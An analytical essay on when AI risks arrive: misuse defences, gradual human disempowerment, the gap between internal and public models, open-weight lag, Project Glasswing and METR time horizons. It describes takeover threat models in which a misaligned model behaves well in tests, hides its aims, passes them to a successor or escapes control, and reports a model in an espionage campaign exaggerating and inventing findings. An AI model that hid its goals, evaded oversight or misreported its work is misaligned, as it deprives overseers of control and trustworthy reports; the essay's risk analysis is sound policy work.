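Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that safeguards inside a model can be the main defence against misuse, because a model often lacks the context to determine how its output will be used. An attacker who wants to trick a company's employee into giving up a password might use AI to read the employee's social media posts and then to write a persuasive email. Each request looks harmless, and a marketing department might make the same ones. Only the attacker's own software links them. They would put the main defences outside the model, in email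 filters, browsers that block malicious websites, and staff training. These already work against human attackers, and defenders can strengthen them.

Their best evidence comes from automated tools for finding software flaws. One kind, the fuzzer, feeds a program large numbers of inputs until something breaks. These tools have been "superhuman" for years, in that they find flaws on a scale no person can match, and anyone can download them for free. Attackers could have gained the most from them, but defenders used them too and had better access to the systems being tested. The tools became a core part of defence, and the cyber-defence industry now pays for much of their development.

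Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could for a time bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think AI may upset the balance again, and that earlier government action might have reduced the harm last time. The precedent is also inexact. A fuzzer finds places where a program fails, and someone still has to work out how to exploit them, but a model such as Mythos Preview can do both without human help.

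For biological attacks, the argument rests on the physical work that remains after someone has the information. An attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how that people usually learn in a lab. Governments can make each step harder now, whatever happens in AI. They can require better screening of synthetic DNA orders, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps by attempting the process themselves. The argument is stronger for materials and equipment than for know-how, because an AI tutor might supply some of the know-how, and experiments are needed to find out how much.

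Kapoor and Narayanan's last argument is that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint. Controls on nuclear weapons have required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, but they have been at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium or similar material. AI has no physical equivalent, and the main techniques for building it are widely known. Narayanan says in his talk that nonproliferation makes shocks "much more sudden". If a breakthrough made training much cheaper, nonproliferation could fail all at once, and a society that had relied on it would have few other defences.

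Even so, they write that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that well-run testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview to cyber defenders, followed this logic, and they call it important but insufficient. In their view, restriction can give defenders at most a few months, because open-weight models follow so closely. Those months are useful only if defenders start work early in them, so even a plan based on resilience has to set its timeline from capability arrival.

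### Thompson's objection

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts the economic half of the argument. He notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, US economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable.

Thompson is much less comfortable about risk. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he argues that every general-purpose technology brings dangers that are hard to predict from earlier ones. He thinks AI is worse in this respect because its new abilities can surprise even its developers. He concludes that the government may have to take extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling AI products that are too dangerous.

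In reply, they name three features that make a measure extraordinary: it acts on harms that people expect but have not yet seen, it restricts someone other than the wrongdoer, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse, and it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They also fear that restrictions would grow. A government that seriously wanted to keep dangerous AI scarce would have to control open-weight models and access to commercial ones, and perhaps approve every new release. They therefore ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

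They point out that governments have overreached before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions on encryption, which now protects online banking and shopping.

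Kapoor and Narayanan show that restriction has serious drawbacks, but they don't fully answer Thompson's point about surprise. Nobody can build a specific defence against an ability that nobody foresaw. General measures, such as faster repair of software flaws and early warning systems, would still help, which is a good reason to fund them. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little of this, and they blame accumulated procedure and too many opportunities to block decisions. A forecast of misuse should therefore assume only the defences that society has actually built.

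### How people could lose influence gradually

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes, in two parts, an AI catastrophe that doesn't begin with a surprise attack. Christiano thinks the usual picture, in which a malicious AI system catches its creators off guard and quickly gains the upper hand, is probably wrong and that his account is more realistic.

The first part of the claim is that measurable goals are easier to pursue than more important goals that are harder to measure. According to the summary in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a sceptical post on LessWrong, this difference is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. Suppose a government uses AI to shorten hospital waiting lists. At first the lists shrink because patients are getting treatment. Later they may shrink because the system has found ways to discourage people from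 joining them. If the same thing happened throughout society, official figures would keep improving while life got worse. The post questions whether this is likely enough to worry about, but doesn't present any of its objections as decisive.

In the second part, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence. Christiano compares this to competitive economies and ecosystems, which also tend to reward whatever is good at spreading. Such behaviour could dominate a system and cause a sudden breakdown, but this would be a catastrophe only if society already depended on these systems.

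By then, people might be unable to undo the changes. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a collective system much more powerful than humans. Almost every actor in the world would oppose undoing the changes, and most of those actors would be AIs. In the recorded talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said the most likely risk was a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains.

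Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power. They think institutions serve people partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, but more because institutions need people. Governments need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and even dictators need most of the population to go along with them. Companies need staff and customers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output pays for labour.

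If AI systems can do the work better and more cheaply, that need disappears. A state funded by the profits of AI companies would have little incentive to listen to its citizens, who would also have lost the power to strike. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers want would not be enough. Even if every system obeyed its owner, pressure from rivals could lead the owners to gradually remove people from important decisions.

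They give four reasons why firms would keep replacing people:

- A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that lets AI decide faster.
- A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train.
- Employers have to follow rules on wages, safety and payroll taxes for human workers, but few such rules apply to AI.
- When people expect AI to take over a skill, they stop learning it and firms stop teaching it, which makes the replacement more likely.

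A government could resist, but the companies that gain from AI would have more money to influence politics and public opinion. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war, a chip shortage or a popular revolt could interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues claim that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping disempowerment, though they don't claim that it is certain.

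### Why this danger follows economic impact

People can't become unnecessary to the economy while they still do most of its work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a chain in which AI becomes capable, its use becomes widespread, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to meet basic needs. However capable a model is, it can't cause these job losses while it is confined to one company's test environment.

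But the usual economic statistics could still look healthy. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of economic influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food, land or energy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy's output rises from 100 to 400 while workers' share falls from 60% to 20%. Workers' total income rises by a third, from 60 to 80, but most of the economy no longer depends on them. In a simplified model in the paper, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Anyone watching for this danger should therefore track labour's share of income and who makes the decisions, as well as growth and wages.

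Some of the damage could come before it shows up in these statistics. Students may give up on a profession because they expect AI to take it over, years before it does. Culture could change with little effect on output, for example if people got most of their news, advice and companionship from AI systems. These effects depend on AI spreading, or on people expecting it to spread, but not on a measurable economic impact. The point of no return could also come well before people fall into poverty, because citizens have the most power to demand protection while the state still needs their work and taxes.

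Narayanan and Kapoor also take slow social damage seriously. If AI is a normal technology, they write, job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy matter much more than the catastrophic risks. But they think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, largely because they expect people to stay in control. In their view, poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to make business sense, so market forces will favour human oversight.

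Kulveit and colleagues expect market forces to do the opposite. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. After a crash, investigators can usually work out which car was at fault. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social media went differently, because researchers still can't agree on how much harm it causes and neither markets nor regulators acted in time. A gradual loss of influence would be more like social media, with no crash to investigate, so Waymo's success is weak evidence that markets would prevent it.

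Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect job losses and political decay as AI spreads through the economy, but expect misuse as soon as attackers have access, with the damage depending on how well society has prepared. They think catastrophic misalignment, if it is possible at all, would come once someone gives a system real power. Christiano, and Kulveit and colleagues, expect humans to start losing influence as AI spreads, and to lose more as the economy changes. Neither gives any reason to think that a stolen model, an engineered virus or a coup by a company's executives could do harm only after AI has spread that widely.

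## The case that the gap between private and public models matters most

Some of the danger may depend on the time between a capability arriving inside a company and reaching the public, rather than on the date of either. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between a company's best internal model and the best model available to the public. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a wide gap makes it easier for a misaligned AI system or a small group of people to take over, and that the gap widens when safety measures only delay release. In 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and the US government restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The post tentatively advises against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

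People who worry mainly about hackers tend to favour delaying the public release of a capable model, giving defenders early access so that they can repair their systems before attackers have anything similar.

The gap between private and public models can grow even if the delay before release stays the same. Suppose a company always releases a model four months after its staff start using it. If AI systems then double the speed of its research, as in Stix and colleagues' calculation, the company makes eight months of progress at the earlier pace during those four months.

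### How an internal model shapes its successor

The post reduces an AI takeover to a loop. A company uses a model internally for AI research, and the model builds a more capable successor, which the company releases. If the successor can take over and has goals that lead it to do so, it does. Otherwise, the company uses it to build the next model.

The post argues that a safety check at release would probably come too late, even though the takeover in this account happens after release. The successor's goals depend on the model that built it, so a model that has its own aims, or that secretly serves a few executives, could pass those aims on before anyone outside the company had seen the successor.

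The AI Futures Project's fictional scenario, *AI 2027*, shows how long the delay might be. A system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills humanity in 2030, at least two years after people lost their chance to prevent it.

The post argues that keeping such a system locked up until it is safe probably wouldn't work. The system might behave well in tests and badly afterwards, or outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back. Competition would push the company to release something so useful, and the system could escape or be stolen. The post therefore calls for safeguards before internal use, when the models are weaker. When a model is nearly able to automate AI research, the post's preferred policy is for the company to release it publicly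 before using it for that research, which would reverse the usual order.

A commenter suggested that models in internal use are much more likely to take over than released ones. According to the post, a takeover from inside the company would require greater capability, but if the commenter is right, a check at release would be even less useful.

The loop is a strong reason to check models before they do AI research, but it doesn't show that delaying release does harm. If a company keeps a model private for six more months and uses it internally just as it would have anyway, the successor will have the same goals as if the company had released the model. The delay makes things worse only if outsiders could have done something useful with the model.

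### What outsiders could do with access

According to the post, safety researchers with access to a better model could study it and use it to speed up their work. Other people could use it to check claims and negotiate agreements, and politicians and voters would see how fast AI was moving. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see the fastest progress, while the public uses models that are months behind. This is one reason nobody takes effective action.

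Sharing a model with chosen partners would provide some of these benefits, but the post's guess is that it would miss most of them. That may be too pessimistic, since a company can withhold a model without keeping it secret. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but published its test results, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes broad discussions about the model within the software industry and with governments. Outsiders still depend, however, on what the company chooses to measure and publish. Anthropic's staff at first overrated Mythos Preview's contributions to research, a mistake that thousands of independent users would probably have corrected sooner.

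Public use is more likely to reveal what a model can do than whether people can trust it, because the model may hide its aims. If it can behave well for professional testers while concealing its goals, it can probably do the same for customers.

### Why exclusive access is dangerous

Someone who wants to seize power gains more from a capable model when nobody else has one. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that a small lead in performance can bring outsized rewards in zero-sum competition, where one side gains only at another's expense. Their examples are financial trading, lawsuits and competition for an audience.

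Much the same is true of a struggle for control of a government. Suppose a faction has an AI system that can break into military networks, plan a campaign and write a persuasive message to each official. The faction has a large advantage if its opponents are using last year's model, and a much smaller one if they have the same system. A capability can therefore be more dangerous when only a few people have it, even if the model works as its owners intend.

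Exclusive access also makes a secret coup, like the one Stix and colleagues describe, harder to stop. The group with access may be much smaller than the company, since a developer can confine a model to one closed team for ordinary security reasons. Courts, journalists and rival politicians would have trouble guarding against a plan that relied on abilities they didn't know existed.

Public release would reduce this advantage but not remove it. The company would still have far more computing power, so it could run many more copies of the model than its opponents. Its staff might also have versions without the safeguards that restrict customers. Publishing the parameters would remove that last difference but would also give criminals an unrestricted model.

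### Which risks a delay reduces

The post's conclusions vary by type of risk. The table shows its predictions for a delay in public release while development and internal use continue at the same pace.

| Type of risk | Expected effect of the delay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse in the next weeks or months | Lower risk | Attackers don't get the model |
| Misuse in the medium term | Unclear | Fewer attackers have the model, but fewer defenders have it too |
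| Misuse in the long term | Probably higher risk | General preparedness may matter more than defences against particular weapons |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Probably higher risk | Outsiders have less chance to understand and respond to progress |
| Extreme concentration of power | Probably higher risk | A few people keep the best model to themselves |

In the post, "medium and long term" means only about one to five years. Its long-term judgement assumes that the worst weapons will come from technologies that future superintelligent systems invent. If so, vaccines and software fixes for today's threats would help less than a society that had handled the arrival of advanced AI well.

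It rates the catastrophic risk from Mythos-level models as quite low, and therefore the benefit of withholding them as small. The choice may be harder for later models, particularly in biology, where attackers probably have a greater advantage over defenders than they do in hacking. But a developer can make a model refuse dangerous biological requests without hindering defenders much, and so might be able to release the model's other abilities.

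The post also discusses a policy of always keeping public models well behind private ones, to give defenders the largest possible lead. This might be the best protection against misuse, but it would be expensive and would require unusual discipline. If the restraint ever broke down, society would have to adjust to one large jump in capability instead of several small ones.

According to the post, the biggest downside of releasing a model may be that it speeds up rivals' research. They could use the model to automate their own work, or train their own models on its answers (distillation). Either would bring advanced AI closer and shrink the leading company's lead, leaving it less time for caution. The post offers a guess that the benefits of release outweigh this downside, but it gives no figures and says the author could easily change their mind.

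Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its public models for frontier AI research. If it succeeds, it will reduce this drawback, but it will also hide from the public the ability that matters most to the post's argument.

The post also allows that delaying releases could have an indirect benefit, because a government that learns to do so may later be willing to delay internal use. People who support a delay for this reason should say so, because the delay itself might increase the risk in the meantime.

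### Adaptation buffers

The argument for delay starts from the falling cost of AI. Pilz and colleagues assume that a model's performance depends on how much its developer spends on computing power. As chips and algorithms improve, the same money buys a better model, and a model of any given quality becomes cheaper. They call these the performance effect and the access effect. The leading company therefore reaches a dangerous capability first and may stay ahead, but smaller developers reach it later.

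In 2017, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, so the cost fell roughly fourfold each year. If a dangerous model that costs $1 billion to train became cheaper at the same rate, a group with $100 million could afford to train one after about 20 months, and a group with $1 million after about five years. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the "critical period". This period can end early if someone steals the model or its developer publishes the parameters.

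The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls this period an "adaptation buffer". She distinguishes rules about the frontier, meaning the best models at any time, from rules about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid. Frontier models need enormous computing centres, which governments can monitor. But a fixed ability needs less computing power each year, and within a couple of years a model that once needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming laptop. To restrict such an ability permanently, governments would have to monitor more and more people, and their efforts would become less effective over time.

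Toner wants governments to use the buffer to prepare, for example by training the operators of power and water systems, stockpiling protective equipment and building the capacity to produce vaccines quickly. In the terms of *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), such measures reduce the harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open-weight equivalents, the limited kind of nonproliferation that Toner supports. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting a dangerous ability earlier, so that preparations start before any model has it. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models able to help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this. A defender who follows her advice would therefore start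 before capability arrival.

She admits that a buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive together or a new technique suddenly makes existing open models better at hacking. A better model also may not help defenders enough. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a protein-prediction system that cannot easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker system.

Toner explicitly excludes AI takeover from her argument. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but none of controlling machines more capable than themselves. Her case for delaying a model's spread therefore doesn't address the AI Futures Project's worries about what the developer does with the model in the meantime.

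### How far open-weight models trail

The length of the buffer depends partly on how soon an open-weight model matches the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that on its broad index of capability, open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind.

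The UK's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, the latter from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI separately evaluated GLM-5.2 in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

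| Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Tester | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek reported | DeepSeek | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | UK AISI | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Attack on a simulated company network | UK AISI | More than 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five broad areas | CAISI | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | CAISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | UK AISI | 4 |
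| GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | CAISI | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated company network | UK AISI | Just under 7 |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of tests. CAISI included private benchmarks, which developers can't train their models on, and V4 Pro looked worse on several tests that DeepSeek had not reported. Easy tests can also hide a gap. On one mathematics benchmark, GLM-5.2 solved 98.6% of the problems, almost matching Mythos Preview's 99.5%. But in tests of how far a model could get in turning known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%.

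The lag also depends on which ability is measured. GLM-5.2 is closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, and closer on short tasks than on long ones. Open models trail by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A government preparing for biological attacks shouldn't assume that a lag measured on cyber tasks applies to biology, and UK AISI warns against such inferences.

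Converting a difference in scores into months adds further uncertainty. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about the same amount, but OpenAI released them roughly eight months apart. The number of months that a given difference represents depends on how quickly the closed models were improving.

These estimates may not hold for Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large advance in hacking. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, provides some evidence on whether they do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that it beat GLM-5.2 but remained well below the frontier. In 41 browser tests, it never gained the ability to run any code it chose, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

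Yet K3 completed the full 32-step attack on the simulated network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best publicly released models. The network had no active defenders, so this result overstates what K3 could do against a well-run company. But it suggests that an attacker who needs only one success may have a useful open model well before any open model matches the frontier on average.

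### Project Glasswing and the time available for repairs

Project Glasswing is the most direct attempt so far to use such a buffer. Anthropic launched it by giving large technology and cybersecurity firms access to Mythos Preview (Nolan, 2026). About 50 initial partners used the model to search for flaws in software that much of the world relies on.

By 22 May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model in an earlier version. Finding flaws had become much easier, but people still had to confirm, report and fix them.

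The delay was worst in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. For flaws of every severity, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes figures of 1,596 reported and 97 known to be repaired, or about 6%.

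Anthropic expected its scans to yield nearly 3,900 serious open-source flaws. Even if maintainers had made all 75 repairs in the six weeks after launch, fixing 3,900 at that pace would take about six years. This illustrates the backlog and is not a forecast, because Anthropic expected repairs to speed up and thought it had missed some that were already made.

A simple sum shows how much time a defender has:

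Spare months = months until an open equivalent − months until the defender gets access − months needed to find, repair and install

The table counts from Glasswing's launch on 7 April and uses UK AISI's lags of four and seven months. Four months was probably too short in this case, because no open model had matched Mythos Preview by the August update to the K3 assessment.

| Defender | Open equivalent | Defender's access | Repairs | Spare months |
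|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial partner, quick repairs | 7 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Partner that joined in June | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Partner that joined in June, shorter lag | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Organisation outside the programme | 7 | 6 | 3 | −2 |

The two-month repair time adds the two weeks that Anthropic reports as its average for patching a serious flaw to the 45 days that the industry usually gives users to install a patch. Three months is the longest that researchers usually wait before publishing a flaw, whether or not anyone has repaired it. The six-month wait in the last row is an assumption. A negative result means attackers would have an equivalent open model before the defender had finished.

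Each organisation therefore has its own buffer, and attackers can look for those whose buffer has run out. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. But it says hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need advanced tools. It also expects many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months of that date, and some could release them without safeguards.

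Giving a defender access a month sooner gains as much time as delaying the open equivalent by a month. Some measures don't need an advanced model, so a hospital can turn on multi-factor authentication and keep better logs today. Weaker public models also help. In three weeks, Anthropic's customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to repair over 2,100 flaws, mostly because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. This supports the AI Futures Project's point that public release brings in more defenders.

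### Opposite advice about Mythos Preview

The two arguments disagree most clearly about Mythos Preview. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released it soon after training. Anthropic argued in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and it kept access limited while defenders made repairs. The post focuses more on what happens inside the company while everyone else waits for access.

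They don't have to disagree about every closed model, because the buffer and the internal-public gap measure different things. If a company's safeguards work, it can release its best model to the public while open-weight models remain months behind. The internal-public gap would then be small, but defenders would still have their buffer. Anthropic tried something like this when it released Fable 5 with restrictions on hacking and biology. However, a jailbreak that removed the restrictions would immediately give attackers the restricted abilities.

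Without reliable safeguards, whether it is better to release or withhold a model depends on what the model can do. If it is excellent at hacking but contributes little to AI research, withholding it protects software and does little to speed up the company's next model. If it can do most AI research but gives attackers little help, withholding it does little to protect software and leaves outsiders unable to follow the company's progress.

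If a model is very good at both, the company has to choose between the two dangers unless it also stops using the model to build a successor. Delaying release on those terms would be consistent with the post's argument, and defenders would have just as much time for repairs. But the company would have to give up months of research while its rivals continued theirs, a much greater sacrifice than postponing a launch.

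## Whether attackers can use a capability before businesses can

Delaying a release protects people from misuse only if attackers would have used the model during the delay. If attackers can skip the organisational changes that slow businesses down, as Kapoor and Narayanan argued in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, serious misuse could come years before AI has a measurable economic impact.

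The less a mistake costs an attacker compared with a business, the less reliable the attacker's tool can be. If a correctly processed invoice saves a firm $10 and a mistake costs it $100, the firm loses money unless its AI system gets at least 91% of invoices right. A fraudster who makes $1,000 from each victim and spends $1 on each failed message breaks even if one message in a thousand works.

But businesses can use unreliable tools too, if checking the output is cheap. If a clerk can spot every mistake for $2 an invoice, and redo the bad ones at the usual cost, the same system saves money once it gets more than 20% of invoices right. Programmers often work this way with AI, running the code it writes and discarding what fails. So attackers should have the largest head start over businesses whose mistakes are expensive or hard to notice.

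### What time horizons imply about the head start

METR's time-horizon measurements give a rough idea of how long the head start might last. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon and estimated it at around 110 minutes for leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3.

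METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. For most tasks, METR hires professionals and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. Both measure how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, which is usually several times faster than a person.

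On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Suppose an attacker can tolerate failing half the time and a business needs 80% success. For a task that takes a person 4 hours 49 minutes, the attacker's head start is:

1. 289 minutes ÷ 27 minutes ≈ 10.7, the factor by which the 80% horizon has to grow
2. log₂(10.7) ≈ 3.4 doublings
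3. 3.4 doublings × 4 months per doubling ≈ 14 months

This assumes that both horizons double every four months. METR says the two trends are very similar. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calculates from METR's data that the 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. If the horizons instead doubled every seven months, the pace METR first found for the years since 2019, the head start would be about 24 months. Faster AI progress therefore shortens the period in which only attackers can use a given ability, though it also brings new abilities sooner.

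The same curve gives a rough idea of the timing at other success rates. For Opus 4.5, the two horizons imply that the odds of success fall by about a third each time task length doubles. The table assumes this pattern holds for later models and that horizons keep doubling every four months.

| Success rate the user needs | When the user can rely on AI for a given task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22 months before a user who needs 50% |
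| 30% | 8 months before |
| 50% | Starting point |
| 80% | 14 months after |
| 95% | 29 months after |

The top and bottom rows are the least certain. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

METR also warns against applying its figures to work in general. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that AI ability varies greatly between types of task. Unlike most real work, the tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score them, and agents do worse on messier tasks. Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a new set of tasks, most of the results fell within the old margins of error, but those margins don't cover accounting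 or fraud. The 14-month gap shows how much a difference in required reliability can matter, but the gap between a real business and a real attacker could be much shorter or longer.

### Repeated attempts and the effect of defence

If an attacker has a 30% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The attacker therefore has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

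Defenders can reduce this by making failure costly. Suppose each failed attempt has a 50% chance of ending the campaign, perhaps because someone notices and shuts the attacker out. The attacker gets a second attempt only if the first one fails and nobody stops the campaign, which happens 35% of the time (70% × 50%). Adding up the chances of success over ten possible attempts gives:

0.3 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35² + … + 0.35⁹) ≈ 46%

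The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of detection. It also includes an attacker whose chance of success per attempt is only 5%, for instance because the target has patched its software.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Overall success at 30% per attempt | Overall success at 5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 40% |
| 10% | 80% | 27% |
| 50% | 46% | 10% |
| 90% | 32% | 6% |

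In this example, repairing software and detecting intruders each cut the attacker's chances of success by more than half, and together they cut them from 97% to 10%, which illustrates the resilience argument. Detection has limits, because a defender who stops 90% of campaigns after one failed attempt still loses to an attacker who succeeds on the first.

Real attempts are not independent either. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would solve 99.9% of the tasks within ten tries. In practice it would probably solve little more than two thirds, because trying again would rarely help on the tasks it always failed.

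An attacker can get around a model's fixed blind spots by choosing another target. A gang that wants money can try hundreds of companies until it finds one with a weakness the model can exploit. A spy who wants the files of one particular ministry can't switch targets, so the blind spots protect that ministry better than they protect companies as a whole.

### AISI's simulated company network

The most relevant public test for these calculations is the 32-step network attack that Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts. AISI calls it "The Last Ones" and estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to explore the network and take full control of it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared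 with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other network, which simulates industrial equipment, and did so in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An attacker with ten independent attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once if the true rate were 30%, but only about a 50% chance if it were 7%.

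The simulation has no active defenders or defensive software, and it starts after the attacker has gained access to the network. Models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore measured the case in the first row of the table above, where failure never ends the campaign. It concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least some small, weakly defended networks on its own, but can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

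Reliability is already much less of an obstacle on shorter tasks that test a single skill. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, even with a fairly low limit on computing. If a model hardly ever fails, attackers gain no head start from tolerating failure. But six self-contained exercises are a small sample, and a real attack has to combine many such skills without attracting attention.

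Security testers hired to break into a company's network can also use a model that usually fails, because they, like criminals, need only one successful attempt to find a weakness. Some businesses can therefore use an unreliable model for hacking as soon as attackers can. They fall behind afterwards, when they have to repair the weaknesses, which is the stage that slowed Project Glasswing.

### An espionage campaign against about 30 organisations

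Attackers have used an unreliable AI system to break into organizations. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers had about 30 targets, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

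Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one sequence, the AI worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The attackers mostly used existing security tools, which they connected to the model with their own software.

The model often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. The operators therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If "a handful" means four, about 13% of the targets were compromised. A firm whose accounting software worked for only 13% of customers would soon go out of business, but an intelligence agency might consider access to four important organisations a success.

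This is good evidence that attackers can use AI before it is reliable enough for most businesses, but weaker evidence that they move first. Claude Code was already a commercial product for programmers, and the spies were using it alongside legitimate customers. The group was also well funded and professionally organised, and it had to build a system around the model, so it did some of the preparation a business would. Anthropic argues that less experienced groups could now mount similar attacks, but its own case isn't an example of this.

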